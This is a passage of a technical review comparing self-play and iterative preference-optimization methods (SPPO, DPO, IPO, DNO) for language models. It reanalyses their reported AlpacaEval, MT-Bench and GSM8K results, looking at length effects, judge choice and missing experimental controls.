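| MPO with and without self-play (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | Same number of prompts | Not stated | Yes: a cost model and GPT-4o |
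| MPO, PPO and iterative DPO (Wang and colleagues) | No: preference model and reward model | Same prompts, but not necessarily the same samples | No: mostly default settings for the baselines | Yes: a benchmark of questions |

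## Experiments that change only the loss function

A comparison of loss functions is easiest to interpret when the starting model, prompts, sampling and annotator are all the same. The SPPO experiments nearly meet these conditions. In the first round, where the conditions match best, SPPO, iterative DPO and iterative IPO have almost the same LC win rate. SPPO scores higher than the other two in the next two rounds, but the final scores of three separate iterative DPO runs with the same ingredients range from six points below SPPO's to one point above it.

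### SPPO, DPO and IPO in one pipeline

Wu and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. They split about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, evenly across three rounds. The current model generated five responses to each prompt, PairRM compared them, and the researchers kept the ones with the highest and lowest average scores. They then trained the model on that pair with one of the three losses.

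All three methods therefore learn from comparisons among the model's own responses, judged by a preference model that can express cycles. If that kind of data helps, it helps iterative DPO as much as SPPO. The methods still differ in more than the loss, because DPO and IPO use only which response won, while SPPO also uses each response's estimated win rate against the five samples.

The researchers tuned each method separately to maximize its PairRM win rate on held-out prompts, but they don't list the values they tried. The table gives their results on four benchmarks. GPT-4 scores the answers to MT-Bench's 80 two-turn questions from 1 to 10, and the Open LLM Leaderboard averages six tests with known answers.

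| Model | LC | Raw | Length (characters) | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | Open LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.11% | 14.72% | 1,676 | 7.51 | 12.6 | 65.74 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.81% | 20.44% | 1,723 | 7.02 | – | 65.62 |
| DPO, round 2 | 24.23% | 24.46% | 2,028 | 7.06 | – | 65.38 |
| DPO, round 3 | 22.30% | 23.39% | 2,189 | 7.09 | – | 64.52 |
| IPO, round 1 | 23.78% | 20.77% | 1,693 | – | – | 66.52 |
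| IPO, round 2 | 21.08% | 23.38% | 2,660 | – | – | 64.66 |
| IPO, round 3 | 20.06% | 22.47% | 2,760 | – | – | 64.72 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79% | 23.51% | 1,855 | 7.21 | 18.7 | 66.67 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.89% | 27.62% | 2,019 | 7.49 | 20.4 | 66.75 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53% | 31.02% | 2,163 | 7.59 | 23.3 | 66.40 |

All three losses use responses from the same model only in the first round. In that round, SPPO's length-controlled lead over DPO is 1 point, less than half a standard error. Without length control, its lead is 3 points, but its answers are also longer.

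In an ablation, Wu and colleagues estimated SPPO's win rates from the chosen pair alone instead of from all five samples, which makes the first round even closer to a pure test of the loss. This version had an LC win rate of 23.85% after one round, within 0.1 points of both DPO and IPO. It reached 26.91% and 28.26% in the next two rounds, so the additional comparisons don't explain SPPO's later lead. Its answers stayed under 2,000 characters on average, shorter than the final DPO model's.

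By the third round, SPPO leads DPO by 6.2 points on LC, or about 2.9 standard errors if the two evaluations are independent. Part of that gap is because DPO's score fell. Against DPO's best round, SPPO leads by 4.3 points, or about two standard errors.

IPO's result is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on the equilibrium. Wu and colleagues say that IPO, like SPPO, can by design reach the Nash equilibrium through repeated rounds, whereas DPO has no such guarantee. Yet IPO finished last on LC, 2.2 points below DPO. (Their text credits IPO with 25.45%, but no IPO round in their table scores that high.)

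Online IPO had beaten online DPO by a wide margin in the summarization experiment by Calandriello and colleagues. That experiment used random pairs for training, as IPO's theory requires, instead of the best and worst of five responses. This difference may be one reason the order reversed.

### A different judge reverses the order

Wu and colleagues also used PairRM to compare the trained models head to head. SPPO and IPO both beat DPO in every round. SPPO beat IPO in the first two rounds, but IPO's final model beat SPPO's. The final models therefore rank IPO, SPPO, DPO with PairRM as judge, but SPPO, DPO, IPO by GPT-4 Turbo's LC win rates.

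SPPO was supposed to solve a game defined by PairRM, but IPO did better than SPPO as measured by PairRM. An equilibrium policy would not lose to any other policy in that game, so SPPO's final model had not reached the equilibrium. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees convergence only for an average over rounds and a small step size. But SPPO scored higher than IPO on AlpacaEval, and success in the game seems an odd explanation for that lead when IPO did better in the game.

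Wu and colleagues suggest that IPO exploited a preference for long answers in PairRM. IPO's answers did grow by about 1,100 characters over the three rounds, but their other results complicate this explanation. When they sampled 16 answers per prompt from the starting model and kept the one PairRM ranked highest, the average length fell from 1,676 characters to 1,529, while the LC win rate rose from 17.11% to 22.45%. The same procedure also shortened the answers of a DPO-trained model. A simple preference for longer text would not have this effect, unless the 16 sampled answers were already shorter than the model's usual answers. PairRM may still favour length on the training prompts or among the responses that IPO produces.

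### Where DPO loses ground

SPPO's advantage is clearest on benchmarks that don't use a model as the judge. Its final average on the Open LLM Leaderboard is 1.9 points above DPO's, and about 92% of that difference comes from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 41.93% to 32.30% over three rounds of DPO and to 37.45% with IPO, but was 42.68% after SPPO. SPPO and DPO score nearly the same on the other five tests.

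SPPO's advantages elsewhere are less certain. Wu and colleagues write that SPPO outperforms iterative DPO and IPO on MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and the Open LLM Leaderboard. But they give no IPO scores for MT-Bench or Arena-Hard, and they tested only one DPO model on Arena-Hard, which another group had trained.

That model comes from Snorkel AI, a company that builds tools for training data. Its recipe was the model for the SPPO experiments: the same starting model, five responses to each of 20,000 prompts per round, PairRM as annotator, and three rounds of DPO on the top and bottom responses. SPPO is ahead of the Snorkel model on every overall score:

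- 28.53% to 26.39% on LC, and 31.02% to 30.22% on raw win rate;
- 7.59 to 7.58 on MT-Bench;
- 23.3 to 20.7 on Arena-Hard;
- 66.40 to 66.31 on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

The largest of the three win-rate gaps is at most about one standard error, and the other two are tiny. SPPO's Arena-Hard result is slightly more impressive than it looks, because that score isn't adjusted for length and the Snorkel model writes longer answers, averaging 2,736 characters on AlpacaEval against SPPO's 2,163. The Snorkel model's GSM8K score also fell, to 36.77%. With Mistral as the starting model, math accuracy fell in two separate DPO runs and one IPO run, but not in the SPPO run.

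The raw win rate of Snorkel AI's Mistral system rose to 34.86% when PairRM chose the best of 16 answers. The system ranked above Claude 3 Opus until length control reversed their order. Snorkel AI had warned that GPT-4 Turbo favours longer responses, that PairRM might too, and that this could have helped the system's leaderboard rank.

### The same DPO recipe, with very different results

A third iterative DPO run scored higher than SPPO. He, Yuan and Gu (2024) used it as a baseline for their own method in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. Yuan and Gu also co-wrote the SPPO paper, so this is a second result from overlapping researchers and not a fully independent check.

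Most of the set-up matches. The starting model is the same and has identical AlpacaEval scores in both papers. The prompts come from UltraFeedback, again in three parts, and PairRM again picks the top and bottom responses for DPO. (He and colleagues give the number of prompts per round as about 2,000 in one place and 20,000 in another, but only the larger figure fits their dataset of 64,000.)

The amount of training differs. He and colleagues report DPO checkpoints from epoch 1 in the first round, epoch 3 in the second and epoch 4 in the third, where an epoch is one pass through the round's data. Wu and colleagues carried the first-epoch SPPO model into each new round and say they selected their DPO checkpoints the same way. If He and colleagues chose their epochs by AlpacaEval score, their figures would also be slightly too high.

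| Final model | LC | Raw | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Wu and colleagues | 22.30% | 23.39% | 2,189 |
| DPO, Snorkel AI | 26.39% | 30.22% | 2,736 |
| SPPO, Wu and colleagues | 28.53% | 31.02% | 2,163 |
| KTO, Contextual AI | 29.71% | 33.23% | 2,521 |
| DPO, He and colleagues | 29.95% | 37.64% | 2,736 |
| DPO with momentum, He and colleagues | 31.73% | 39.38% | 2,950 |

The three DPO models span 7.7 points on LC and 14.3 points on raw win rate. Both ranges are larger than SPPO's lead over the DPO baseline in the SPPO paper. The 7.7-point gap is about 3.5 standard errors, too large for sampling error in the prompts to explain, so the models really differ even though their descriptions are nearly the same.

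The DPO baselines already differed after one round. He and colleagues' first model wrote responses averaging 2,369 characters, compared with 1,723 for Wu and colleagues'. Its raw win rate was 10 points higher, but its LC win rate was only 1.5 points higher. The LC win rate then rose to 26.92% in the second round and 29.95% in the third, whereas Wu and colleagues' DPO run got worse in its last round. The DPO loss therefore does not always make scores fall in later rounds.

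The best DPO baseline and SPPO are effectively tied on length-controlled (LC) win rate, with a gap of 1.4 points, or about 0.6 standard errors. The 6.6-point gap in raw win rate is larger than chance would explain, but the DPO answers are about a quarter longer. SPPO's shorter answers save users reading time.

Controlling for length shrinks the gaps between the final models in the table but doesn't change their order. It reverses one comparison between rounds. The second-round DPO model from He and colleagues beats SPPO's final model on raw win rate, 32.54% to 31.02%, but loses on length-controlled (LC) win rate, 26.92% to 28.53%.

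DPO does less well on MT-Bench. In the runs by He and colleagues, DPO's MT-Bench score fell from 7.63 after the first round to 7.52 and then 7.43, while its AlpacaEval scores rose. The same starting model scored 7.64 in their evaluation and 7.51 in the one by Wu and colleagues, a difference of 0.13, which is larger than the 0.08 that SPPO gained over the starting model. Still, SPPO at least matched the starting model, while DPO fell below it in both papers.

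### Momentum as a stronger update

The method from He and colleagues also aims to maximize reward when it uses the DPO loss. After each round, they take the change in the model's parameters since the previous round and add another 30% of it before sampling new responses. This step, known in optimization as momentum, needs no additional training data.

Under Bradley-Terry, three exact rounds of ordinary DPO with a moving reference give an ideal policy proportional to π_ref · exp(3r/β). With momentum of 0.3, the coefficient on the reward is 1/β after the first round and 1.3/β after the extra step. It rises to 2.3/β after the second round, 2.69/β after the next extra step, and 3.69/β after the third round. Ordinary DPO would have the same ideal policy if β were lowered by about a fifth.

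This version reached an LC win rate of 31.73%, the highest in the table, but its 1.8-point lead over ordinary DPO is less than one standard error. He and colleagues also tried six momentum step sizes after the first round. As the step grew from 0.1 to 0.6, the LC win rates were 27.41%, 25.30%, 28.23%, 24.40%, 25.52% and 26.57%. This up-and-down variation probably reflects noise more than the step size. The standard deviation of the six scores is 1.4 points, the same size as the LC gap between SPPO and the best DPO baseline.

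### S-SPPO and a second evaluation protocol

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, tried to fix a weakness in SPPO's training signal. They found that PairRM often gives a confident verdict on two responses that mean nearly the same thing. SPPO then tries to make one much more likely and the other much less likely. Their first change pulls each target win rate towards one half, according to how similar the two responses are:

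calibrated win rate = 1/2 + (1 − S) · (win rate − 1/2),

where S is a similarity score from a small text-embedding model. If a response has a win rate of 90% and S is 0.9, the calibrated win rate is 54%. The second change adds a penalty when the trained model represents the winner and loser with similar internal vectors.

The first change, applied to every pair of responses, never turns a win into a loss. Without a KL penalty, a response that beats all the others remains the equilibrium as long as no S equals 1. Under Bradley-Terry, the ideal policy is therefore the same as SPPO's, so any improvement must come from how training reaches that policy.

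Chen and colleagues show that the second change could move the equilibrium by at most 2λM, where λ is the penalty's weight and M is its largest possible value. They set λ to 1, and M is 1 for vectors of unit length, so the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because win rates never exceed 1.

They also write that they implemented iterative DPO and IPO in SPPO's pipeline. In every round, their AlpacaEval scores and lengths for both methods match those Wu and colleagues published, digit for digit. Two separate training runs would almost never agree so closely, so these scores should not count as a replication.

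Chen and colleagues provide new evidence with a second evaluation of SPPO. They generated new answers with the published SPPO models and scored them with another configuration of AlpacaEval's judge. They call the two configurations the GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo annotators, although the file names of both refer to GPT-4 Turbo. Each cell below gives the LC win rate, raw win rate and average length.

| Model | Original protocol | Second protocol |
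|---|---|---|
| Mistral, starting model | 17.11% / 14.72% / 1,676 | 18.84% / 15.38% / 1,622 |
| Mistral, SPPO round 1 | 24.79% / 23.51% / 1,855 | 28.80% / 29.51% / 2,028 |
| Mistral, SPPO round 2 | 26.89% / 27.62% / 2,019 | 32.60% / 35.31% / 2,172 |
| Mistral, SPPO round 3 | 28.53% / 31.02% / 2,163 | 34.90% / 39.46% / 2,294 |
| Mistral, S-SPPO round 1 | 24.28% / 25.02% / 2,039 | 28.34% / 29.18% / 2,039 |
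| Mistral, S-SPPO round 2 | 28.22% / 31.42% / 2,206 | 34.89% / 38.04% / 2,206 |
| Mistral, S-SPPO round 3 | 30.84% / 35.09% / 2,326 | 36.13% / 40.26% / 2,326 |
| Llama, starting model | 22.92% / 22.57% / 1,899 | 28.31% / 28.52% / 1,975 |
| Llama, SPPO round 1 | 31.73% / 31.74% / 1,962 | 35.69% / 36.29% / 2,010 |
| Llama, SPPO round 2 | 35.15% / 35.98% / 2,021 | 42.24% / 43.42% / 2,070 |
| Llama, SPPO round 3 | 38.77% / 39.85% / 2,066 | 44.79% / 46.84% / 2,128 |
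| Llama, S-SPPO round 1 | 31.33% / 34.72% / 2,114 | 38.18% / 40.37% / 2,114 |
| Llama, S-SPPO round 2 | 37.07% / 42.07% / 2,208 | 44.77% / 48.47% / 2,208 |
| Llama, S-SPPO round 3 | 40.95% / 46.52% / 2,287 | 47.46% / 52.19% / 2,287 |

Changing the protocol alone raised the LC win rate of SPPO's final Mistral model by 6.4 points, as much as its original lead over DPO. The starting model gained only 1.7 points, so SPPO's improvement over it is larger under the second protocol. SPPO's lead over DPO remains untested under that protocol because Chen and colleagues did not use it to score any DPO or IPO model. The Snorkel model is publicly available, so anyone could cheaply fill part of this gap by scoring it.

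The SPPO answers in the two columns come from separate generations, and the new ones are longer, so the second column gives the fairer comparison between SPPO and S-SPPO. In that column, the final LC gap is 1.2 points for Mistral and 2.7 for Llama, at most about one standard error. Llama's raw win-rate gap of 5.4 points is more convincing, though S-SPPO's answers are 7% longer. On the original protocol, S-SPPO's Mistral model scores lower than DPO with momentum on both LC and raw win rate.

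For Llama 3 8B Instruct, whether more rounds of SPPO help depends on the benchmark. The LC win rate rises every round, and so does the Open LLM Leaderboard average that Wu and colleagues report, from 69.35 to 69.91 to 70.29. But the Arena-Hard score falls from 31.0 to 30.1 to 29.8, and MT-Bench from 8.01 to 7.97 to 7.93. Chen and colleagues describe the Arena-Hard result as a severe collapse, but a fall of 1.2 points is well within sampling error. S-SPPO's scores rise, to 31.5 on Arena-Hard and 8.22 on MT-Bench. With Mistral, the final Arena-Hard scores are effectively tied, at 23.9 for S-SPPO and 23.3 for SPPO.

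Research groups report different effects even on GSM8K, a test with fixed answers. Wu and colleagues found that SPPO lowered Llama's accuracy from 75.89% to 74.91%, while Chen and colleagues measured a rise from 76.4% to 78.2% for the published SPPO model. Small changes in GSM8K accuracy therefore mean little, but this variation does not explain the drop of nearly 10 points after DPO.

### Does SPPO's loss raise the likelihood of good responses?

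Wu and colleagues attribute SPPO's advantage to its separate targets for the winner and the loser. Let a be the change in the winner's log-probability since the start of the round, divided by η, and let b be the same quantity for the loser. If SPPO has only one pair and a definite winner, the IPO and SPPO losses are

IPO: (a − b − 1)²

SPPO: (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)².

Like the DPO loss, the IPO loss depends only on the gap between a and b. It is zero at a = 1/2 and b = −1/2, where the winner has become more likely, but also at a = −2 and b = −3, where both responses have become less likely, the loser more so. The SPPO loss at the second point is 12.5.

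Some algebra makes the relationship exact. SPPO's loss equals

½(a − b − 1)² + ½(a + b)²,

which is half the IPO loss plus a penalty that keeps the two changes equal and opposite. The penalty contains no information about which response people prefer, and nothing in it depends on cycles or on an opponent.

Such a penalty could matter because the winner and loser usually share a lot of text. Two answers about the wine stain might both begin by telling the user to blot it. Training that makes the losing answer less likely can then make those shared words less likely, and so make the winning answer less likely too. Wu and colleagues cite Pal and colleagues, who observed that DPO lowers the loser's likelihood but barely changes the winner's.

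At the step size used in the experiments, η = 1,000, however, the penalty is weak. Suppose the log-probabilities of both responses fall by 50, which makes a typical token in a 500-token answer about 10% less likely. Then a and b are both −0.05, and SPPO pushes the winner up with a weight of 0.55 and the loser down with a weight of 0.45, while IPO pushes both equally. At the start of a round, when a and b are zero, all three losses push the winner up and the loser down by equal amounts.

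SPPO's use of win rates could also contribute. A response that wins 90% of the time initially gets eight times as strong a push as one that wins 55% of the time, whereas DPO initially gives every pair the same weight. SPPO should therefore be less sensitive to the annotator's choices between nearly equal responses, though the overconfidence that Chen and colleagues found in PairRM would reduce this benefit.

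Wu and colleagues do not report how the likelihoods of winners and losers changed in their own runs, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. The GSM8K results fit it, since a model that makes all its sampled answers less likely may also lose abilities that training did not target. The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that SPPO stayed closer to the starting model. As with INPO, the final models' KL divergences would help distinguish the two explanations.

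The model from Contextual AI offers some indirect evidence. Its method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), has separate loss terms for good and bad responses, a similarity to SPPO that Wu and colleagues acknowledge, but it is not based on a game. According to He and colleagues, the model used the same starting model, prompts and training pipeline as the Snorkel model. Its LC win rate of 29.71% is slightly higher than SPPO's. But separate terms are not needed to reach that level, since He and colleagues' DPO baseline reached 29.95% with a purely pairwise loss.

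Wu and colleagues also show that SPPO's loss is closely related to policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method, with the win rate against the round's starting policy as the reward, so SPPO maximizes a fixed reward within each round. If SPPO's advantage comes from the ½(a + b)² term, adding that term to iterative DPO should produce much of the same gain, even with a reward model whose preferences can never form a cycle.

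## An independent re-implementation of Direct Nash Optimization

SPPO has its own loss function, but the version of DNO that Rosset and colleagues ran on language models approximates the exact method by using the DPO loss on filtered pairs. Any advantage over ordinary iterative DPO must therefore come from how it collects and selects pairs. Tsai and colleagues tested the procedure on two other models and also found large gains. They then removed or changed one part at a time, and the results suggest that the length-controlled gains depend on responses from a stronger model, but this conclusion rests almost entirely on the length adjustment.

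### The original result

In 2024, Rosset and colleagues reported a length-controlled (LC) win rate of 33% on AlpacaEval 2.0 for a 7-billion-parameter model, a record for that size at the time. GPT-4 Turbo rated the training responses, wrote a response to each prompt that competed with the model's own, and was both the opponent and the judge on the benchmark. The LC win rate rose from 10.76% to 33.05%. The abstract describes a rise from 7% to 33%, but the 7% is a raw win rate.

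That run used about 600,000 prompts over six rounds, and the paper gives no DPO baseline at that scale. The comparison with other methods comes from a smaller experiment, with three rounds on the 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts.

| Model | LC | Raw | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.76% | 6.99% | 1,174 |
| Supervised training on GPT-4 Turbo's responses | 11.62% | 7.96% | 1,420 |
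| GPT-4 Turbo's response always wins (SPIN) | 16.18% | 16.13% | 1,922 |
| Offline DPO | 19.49% | 18.22% | 1,884 |
| DNO, only pairs that GPT-4 Turbo's response wins | 21.61% | 19.21% | 1,795 |
| DNO, three rounds | 22.59% | 24.97% | 2,228 |
| DNO, six rounds, ten times the prompts | 33.05% | 34.38% | 2,683 |

DNO's LC lead over offline DPO is 3.1 points, or about 1.5 standard errors. The raw lead of 6.8 points is more convincing, although DNO's answers are 18% longer. Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, mostly from other models, so it could be behind because it lacks fresh samples. Training directly on GPT-4 Turbo's responses raised the LC win rate by less than 1 point, so imitation alone doesn't explain DNO's gain.

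In another test, Rosset and colleagues pooled the pairs from all three rounds and trained once from the starting model. The LC win rate was 18.58%, four points lower than with separate rounds. But when the reference moves, DPO's target gets further from the starting model with each round, so a single pass would need a smaller β to have the same target. The lower score therefore doesn't show that the order of the rounds matters.

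The model's training samples averaged 162 words before the first round, 671 after it, and 361 after the second. Rosset and colleagues interpret the spike in length as computation wasted on a spurious signal. In the larger run, the first round lowered the LC win rate to 8.96% but raised the raw win rate to 10.67%, as average length more than doubled. Math accuracy also fell in the smaller run, from 63.5% to 54.2% on GSM8K over three rounds, much as it had for the iterative DPO models in the SPPO comparison.

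### Gains on two other models

Tsai and colleagues at Synopsys, a chip-design software company, implemented Direct Nash Optimization from its published description. They ran their experiments in the second half of 2024 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. GPT-4o wrote one response to each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts and rated it alongside five samples from the model. Each of the three rounds used a third of the prompts, plus up to 30% of the pairs from the previous round and 15% of those from the round before that.

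They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval's prompts against two opponents, GPT-4o and an older GPT-4 model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | LC / raw against GPT-4o | LC / raw against older GPT-4 | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, starting model | 31.71 / 35.51% | 49.64 / 62.19% | 2,237 |
| Llama 8B, offline DPO | 37.02 / 37.58% | 66.40 / 54.12% | 2,173 |
| Llama 8B, DNO round 1 | 39.01 / 43.04% | 61.44 / 68.45% | 3,281 |
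| Llama 8B, DNO round 2 | 41.57 / 44.66% | 64.87 / 71.37% | 3,626 |
| Llama 8B, DNO round 3 | 45.32 / 48.26% | 70.18 / 74.60% | 3,786 |
| Llama 70B | 41.40 / 39.94% | 55.23 / 67.64% | 1,873 |
| Mistral 7B, starting model | 6.77 / 5.47% | 18.40 / 18.66% | 1,375 |
| Mistral 7B, offline DPO | 7.05 / 5.85% | 23.27 / 24.63% | 1,465 |
| Mistral 7B, DNO round 1 | 9.94 / 10.64% | 33.62 / 35.12% | 2,424 |
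| Mistral 7B, DNO round 2 | 13.62 / 13.45% | 38.67 / 40.17% | 5,365 |
| Mistral 7B, DNO round 3 | 18.44 / 18.53% | 38.20 / 37.85% | 7,506 |

Three rounds of DNO raised Llama's LC win rate against GPT-4o by 13.6 points and Mistral's by 11.7, both more than five standard errors. DNO also beat offline DPO by 8.3 points on Llama and 11.4 on Mistral, leads that are also too large to attribute to the sample of prompts. Each result comes from a single training run, but the procedure clearly raises this kind of score on more than one model.

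The tuned 8B Llama model scored above the 70B version against both opponents. It came close to GPT-4o, with 388 wins, 416 losses and one tie. Tsai and colleagues don't treat these results as a ranking, because GPT-4o was both judge and annotator, and its own responses were the winners in 23–67% of each round's new training pairs.

Average answer length grew by 69% for Llama and more than fivefold for Mistral. The models can't have learned to write longer answers from the length of GPT-4o's responses, which averaged between 1,148 and 1,446 characters across the three Mistral rounds. The rating instructions also reward concise answers. About 5% of the final Llama model's answers reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token limit, which raised its average well above the median of 2,796 characters.

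Some of the growth in Mistral's answer length may come from how the evaluation generated answers. The second-round model averaged 5,365 characters on AlpacaEval but 2,951 on the next round's training prompts. Besides the different prompts, the sampling also differed. On AlpacaEval the model almost always chose the most probable next token, which can make a small model get stuck repeating itself. Tsai and colleagues did not measure how many of Mistral's answers reached the length limit.

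### Three runs of the same procedure

Two other runs in the study nominally follow the same procedure as the main Llama run, with five samples per prompt, GPT-4o's responses, and a minimum rating margin of two. One is the reference run for most of the ablations. The other is part of a test of different margins, which used its own scripts.

| Run | LC against GPT-4o | Raw against GPT-4o | Length (characters) |
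|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 45.32% | 48.26% | 3,786 |
| Reference run for the ablations | 43.90% | 41.77% | 5,324 |
| Margin test | 37.72% | 42.92% | 2,931 |

The scores span 7.6 points on LC and 6.5 on raw win rate, both more than 2.5 standard errors. Tsai and colleagues can't separate the effect of the different scripts from variation between runs, so they compare the margin runs only with each other. The margin test's limit of 2,000 training steps per round probably doesn't explain its lower LC score, because 2,000 steps at 32 pairs each can cover 64,000 pairs, and the test selected only 55,402 at this margin.

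### What the ablations change

All runs in the next table used Llama and three rounds. The first four follow the full procedure with different numbers of samples per prompt, and each of the others changes one rule. The adjustment column is the LC win rate minus the raw win rate.

| Run | LC against GPT-4o | Raw against GPT-4o | Adjustment (points) | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure, 1 sample | 44.90% | 39.68% | +5.2 | 3,251 |
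| Full procedure, 3 samples | 45.96% | 41.37% | +4.6 | 2,700 |
| Full procedure, 5 samples | 43.90% | 41.77% | +2.1 | 5,324 |
| Full procedure, 7 samples | 44.15% | 38.75% | +5.4 | 3,116 |
| No GPT-4o responses | 36.97% | 40.91% | −3.9 | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's response always wins | 35.17% | 41.99% | −6.8 | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that GPT-4o's response wins | 37.98% | 38.62% | −0.6 | 4,802 |
| No replay of earlier pairs | 35.00% | 41.61% | −6.6 | 2,489 |

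Without GPT-4o's responses, the LC win rate fell from 43.9% to 37.0%, about the same as offline DPO's 37.0%. Tsai and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because the two runs used different data and amounts of training. The result therefore doesn't establish that self-play adds nothing without the stronger model's answers. The model trained only on its own responses still finished 5.3 points above the starting model, a gain of about two standard errors.

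The run with one sample per prompt supports the same conclusion. Every training pair in that run compares the model's single response with GPT-4o's. The run had only 6,733 training pairs, a tenth as many as the five-sample run, yet its LC win rate was 44.9%, and win rates across the runs with one to seven samples differed by at most 2.1 points. Training only on comparisons with GPT-4o therefore gave an LC win rate about 8 points higher than training only on comparisons among the model's own responses. In a talk on his and his colleagues' work, Corby Rosset likewise said that comparisons with a stronger model's outputs bring even bigger improvements.

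The raw win rates do not support this conclusion. The one-sample run scored 39.7%, slightly below the 40.9% of the run without GPT-4o's responses. The four full-procedure runs scored between 38.8% and 41.8%, and the four restricted runs scored between 38.6% and 42.0%. The two groups separate only after the length adjustment.

Average length doesn't explain the adjustment. The three-sample run and the run without GPT-4o's responses have almost the same average length and raw win rate, but their LC win rates differ by 9 points. The regression uses the difference in length on each prompt, so the adjustment depends on which answers are long and whether those answers win.

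If most of a model's answers are longer than GPT-4o's, a positive adjustment means the regression estimated that length hurt that model's win rate. The full procedure may produce good answers that would win more often if they were shorter. Or a minority of its answers may ramble or break off at the token limit, and the regression may count those losses as an effect of length, as it did with the truncated GPT-4 answers that Dubois and colleagues tested.

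In a separate Llama run, which had supervised training followed by three rounds of DNO, the raw and LC win rates moved in opposite directions. Between the second and third rounds, average length rose from 2,285 to 4,342 characters. The raw win rate against the older GPT-4 fell from 72.4% to 69.3%, but the LC win rate rose from 55.1% to 69.0%. Offline DPO's lead over the first two rounds of DNO against that opponent also depends on the length adjustment. The adjustment raised offline DPO's score by 12 points but lowered the starting model's by 13, even though the two models' answers have nearly the same average length.

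Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the full selection rule mainly improves the LC win rate, and that they have not validated the adjustment for answers this long. Reading the longest answers, or comparing only answers of similar length, would help distinguish the two explanations.

The replay result has slightly broader support than the table shows. The run without replay started from a model that had already gone through supervised training, so it should be compared with the separate run described above, which had an LC win rate of 44.9% and a raw win rate of 45.1%. Removing replay therefore lowered the LC win rate by 9.9 points and the raw win rate by 3.5, though the raw difference is only about 1.4 standard errors.

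The effect of the selection rules also has a plausible explanation. GPT-4o rated Llama's responses 1.58 points below its own on average in the first round but 0.26 points above them in the third. In the third round's selected pairs between the two, Llama's response won 7,602 times and GPT-4o's won 6,057 times. A rule that always makes GPT-4o's response the winner would therefore contradict GPT-4o's own ratings in many of these pairs. But the change in ratings isn't a clean measure of progress. The average for GPT-4o's responses fell from 4.86 to 4.26 even though it produced them the same way throughout, either because the later prompts were harder or because it was scoring them next to better responses.

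In both studies, the full selection rule gave the highest LC win rate, and the rule where the stronger model always wins gave the lowest. When Rosset and colleagues allowed the model's own responses to win, the raw win rate rose by 5.8 points and the LC win rate by 1.0. But in the re-implementation, the raw win rate rose by 3.2 points and the LC win rate by 5.9.

The minimum rating margin made little difference. Margins from one to five gave LC win rates between 36.6% and 39.0%, although the number of selected pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815. The model trained on 1,815 pairs scored 6 points above the starting model, a surprisingly large gain from only about 57 batches, so the count may leave out some of the data. All five runs filtered pairs, so the test doesn't show whether filtering is better than no filtering.

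### A different annotator with the same judge

Tsai and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o as annotator with a larger open model from the same family as the model being trained. Llama 3.1 70B rated the responses for Llama 8B, and Mistral Large rated them for Mistral 7B.

| Model and annotator | LC against GPT-4o | Raw against GPT-4o | Share of LC gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, GPT-4o | 45.32% | 48.26% | – |
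| Llama 8B, Llama 70B | 40.13% | 47.45% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B, GPT-4o | 18.44% | 18.53% | – |
| Mistral 7B, Mistral Large | 16.30% | 17.81% | 82% |

Both models kept about 94% of the gain in raw win rate. Against the older GPT-4, the Llama run kept 45% of the length-controlled gain, and the Mistral run matched its counterpart that used GPT-4o's ratings. A developer can therefore run the rating step without a proprietary model.

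GPT-4o still decided who won, so this experiment doesn't test whether the gains survive a change of judge. Changing the annotator produces a different trained model. If its score falls, the new annotator may have given less accurate ratings, or the model may have learned less about GPT-4o's preferences. To test a change of judge, another model would have to compare the same answers from the same trained models. If the run with GPT-4o's ratings kept its 5-point LC lead over the run with Llama 70B's, better ratings would be the more likely explanation. A much smaller lead would point to preference leakage.

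GPT-4o may still have been used in training after the swap. Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the competing responses in these runs, so they limit their conclusion to the rating step.

### Undertuned baselines and missing controls

The study also includes SPPO and online DPO, which reached LC win rates of 31.3% and 29.9% against GPT-4o, below the starting model's 31.7%. Tsai and colleagues tried only two learning rates for each method and draw no conclusions about either. Tuning could matter considerably, since win rates against the older GPT-4 differed by 5–10 points between the two learning rates. DNO without GPT-4o's responses, which is itself a form of online DPO with more than two candidates per prompt, also scored 7 LC points higher than the online DPO run.

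If they chose the learning rates using the same AlpacaEval scores that they report, those scores are somewhat too high. They recommend making that choice on separate data. They also name several experiments that would make the results easier to interpret:

- **Offline DPO with the ablations' training budget.** This would test whether the amount of training explains why offline DPO matched DNO without GPT-4o's responses.
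- **Offline DPO on the first round's DNO pairs,** with the same starting model, selection rule and number of updates. This would show whether sampling again in each round adds anything to one round of rated data.
- **Supervised training on GPT-4o's responses.** Their supervised baseline used responses from 2023 models, many of them probably weaker than Llama 3.1 8B. They cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that a weak source of examples largely explains the apparent advantage of training on AI feedback.
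- **Several values of β at a fixed margin,** to test the theoretical argument for discarding pairs with similar ratings.
- **Repeated runs and a broader evaluation,** with a judge from outside the GPT family, an independent benchmark, comparisons at matched length, and tests for lost abilities.

They also included no human evaluation and did not test whether DNO handles intransitive preferences. Even a clear win over iterative DPO in these controls would not show that it does, because the advantage could come entirely from better training pairs.

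## Counting samples, annotations and training steps

Most of the controls missing from the DNO study concern its budget. A method can come out ahead because it generated more responses, used more annotation or trained for longer. A fair comparison of self-play with iterative DPO would hold all of these equal:

- the prompts, and how developers divide them into rounds;
- the number of responses the model generates;
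- the number of annotator calls, and the cost of each;
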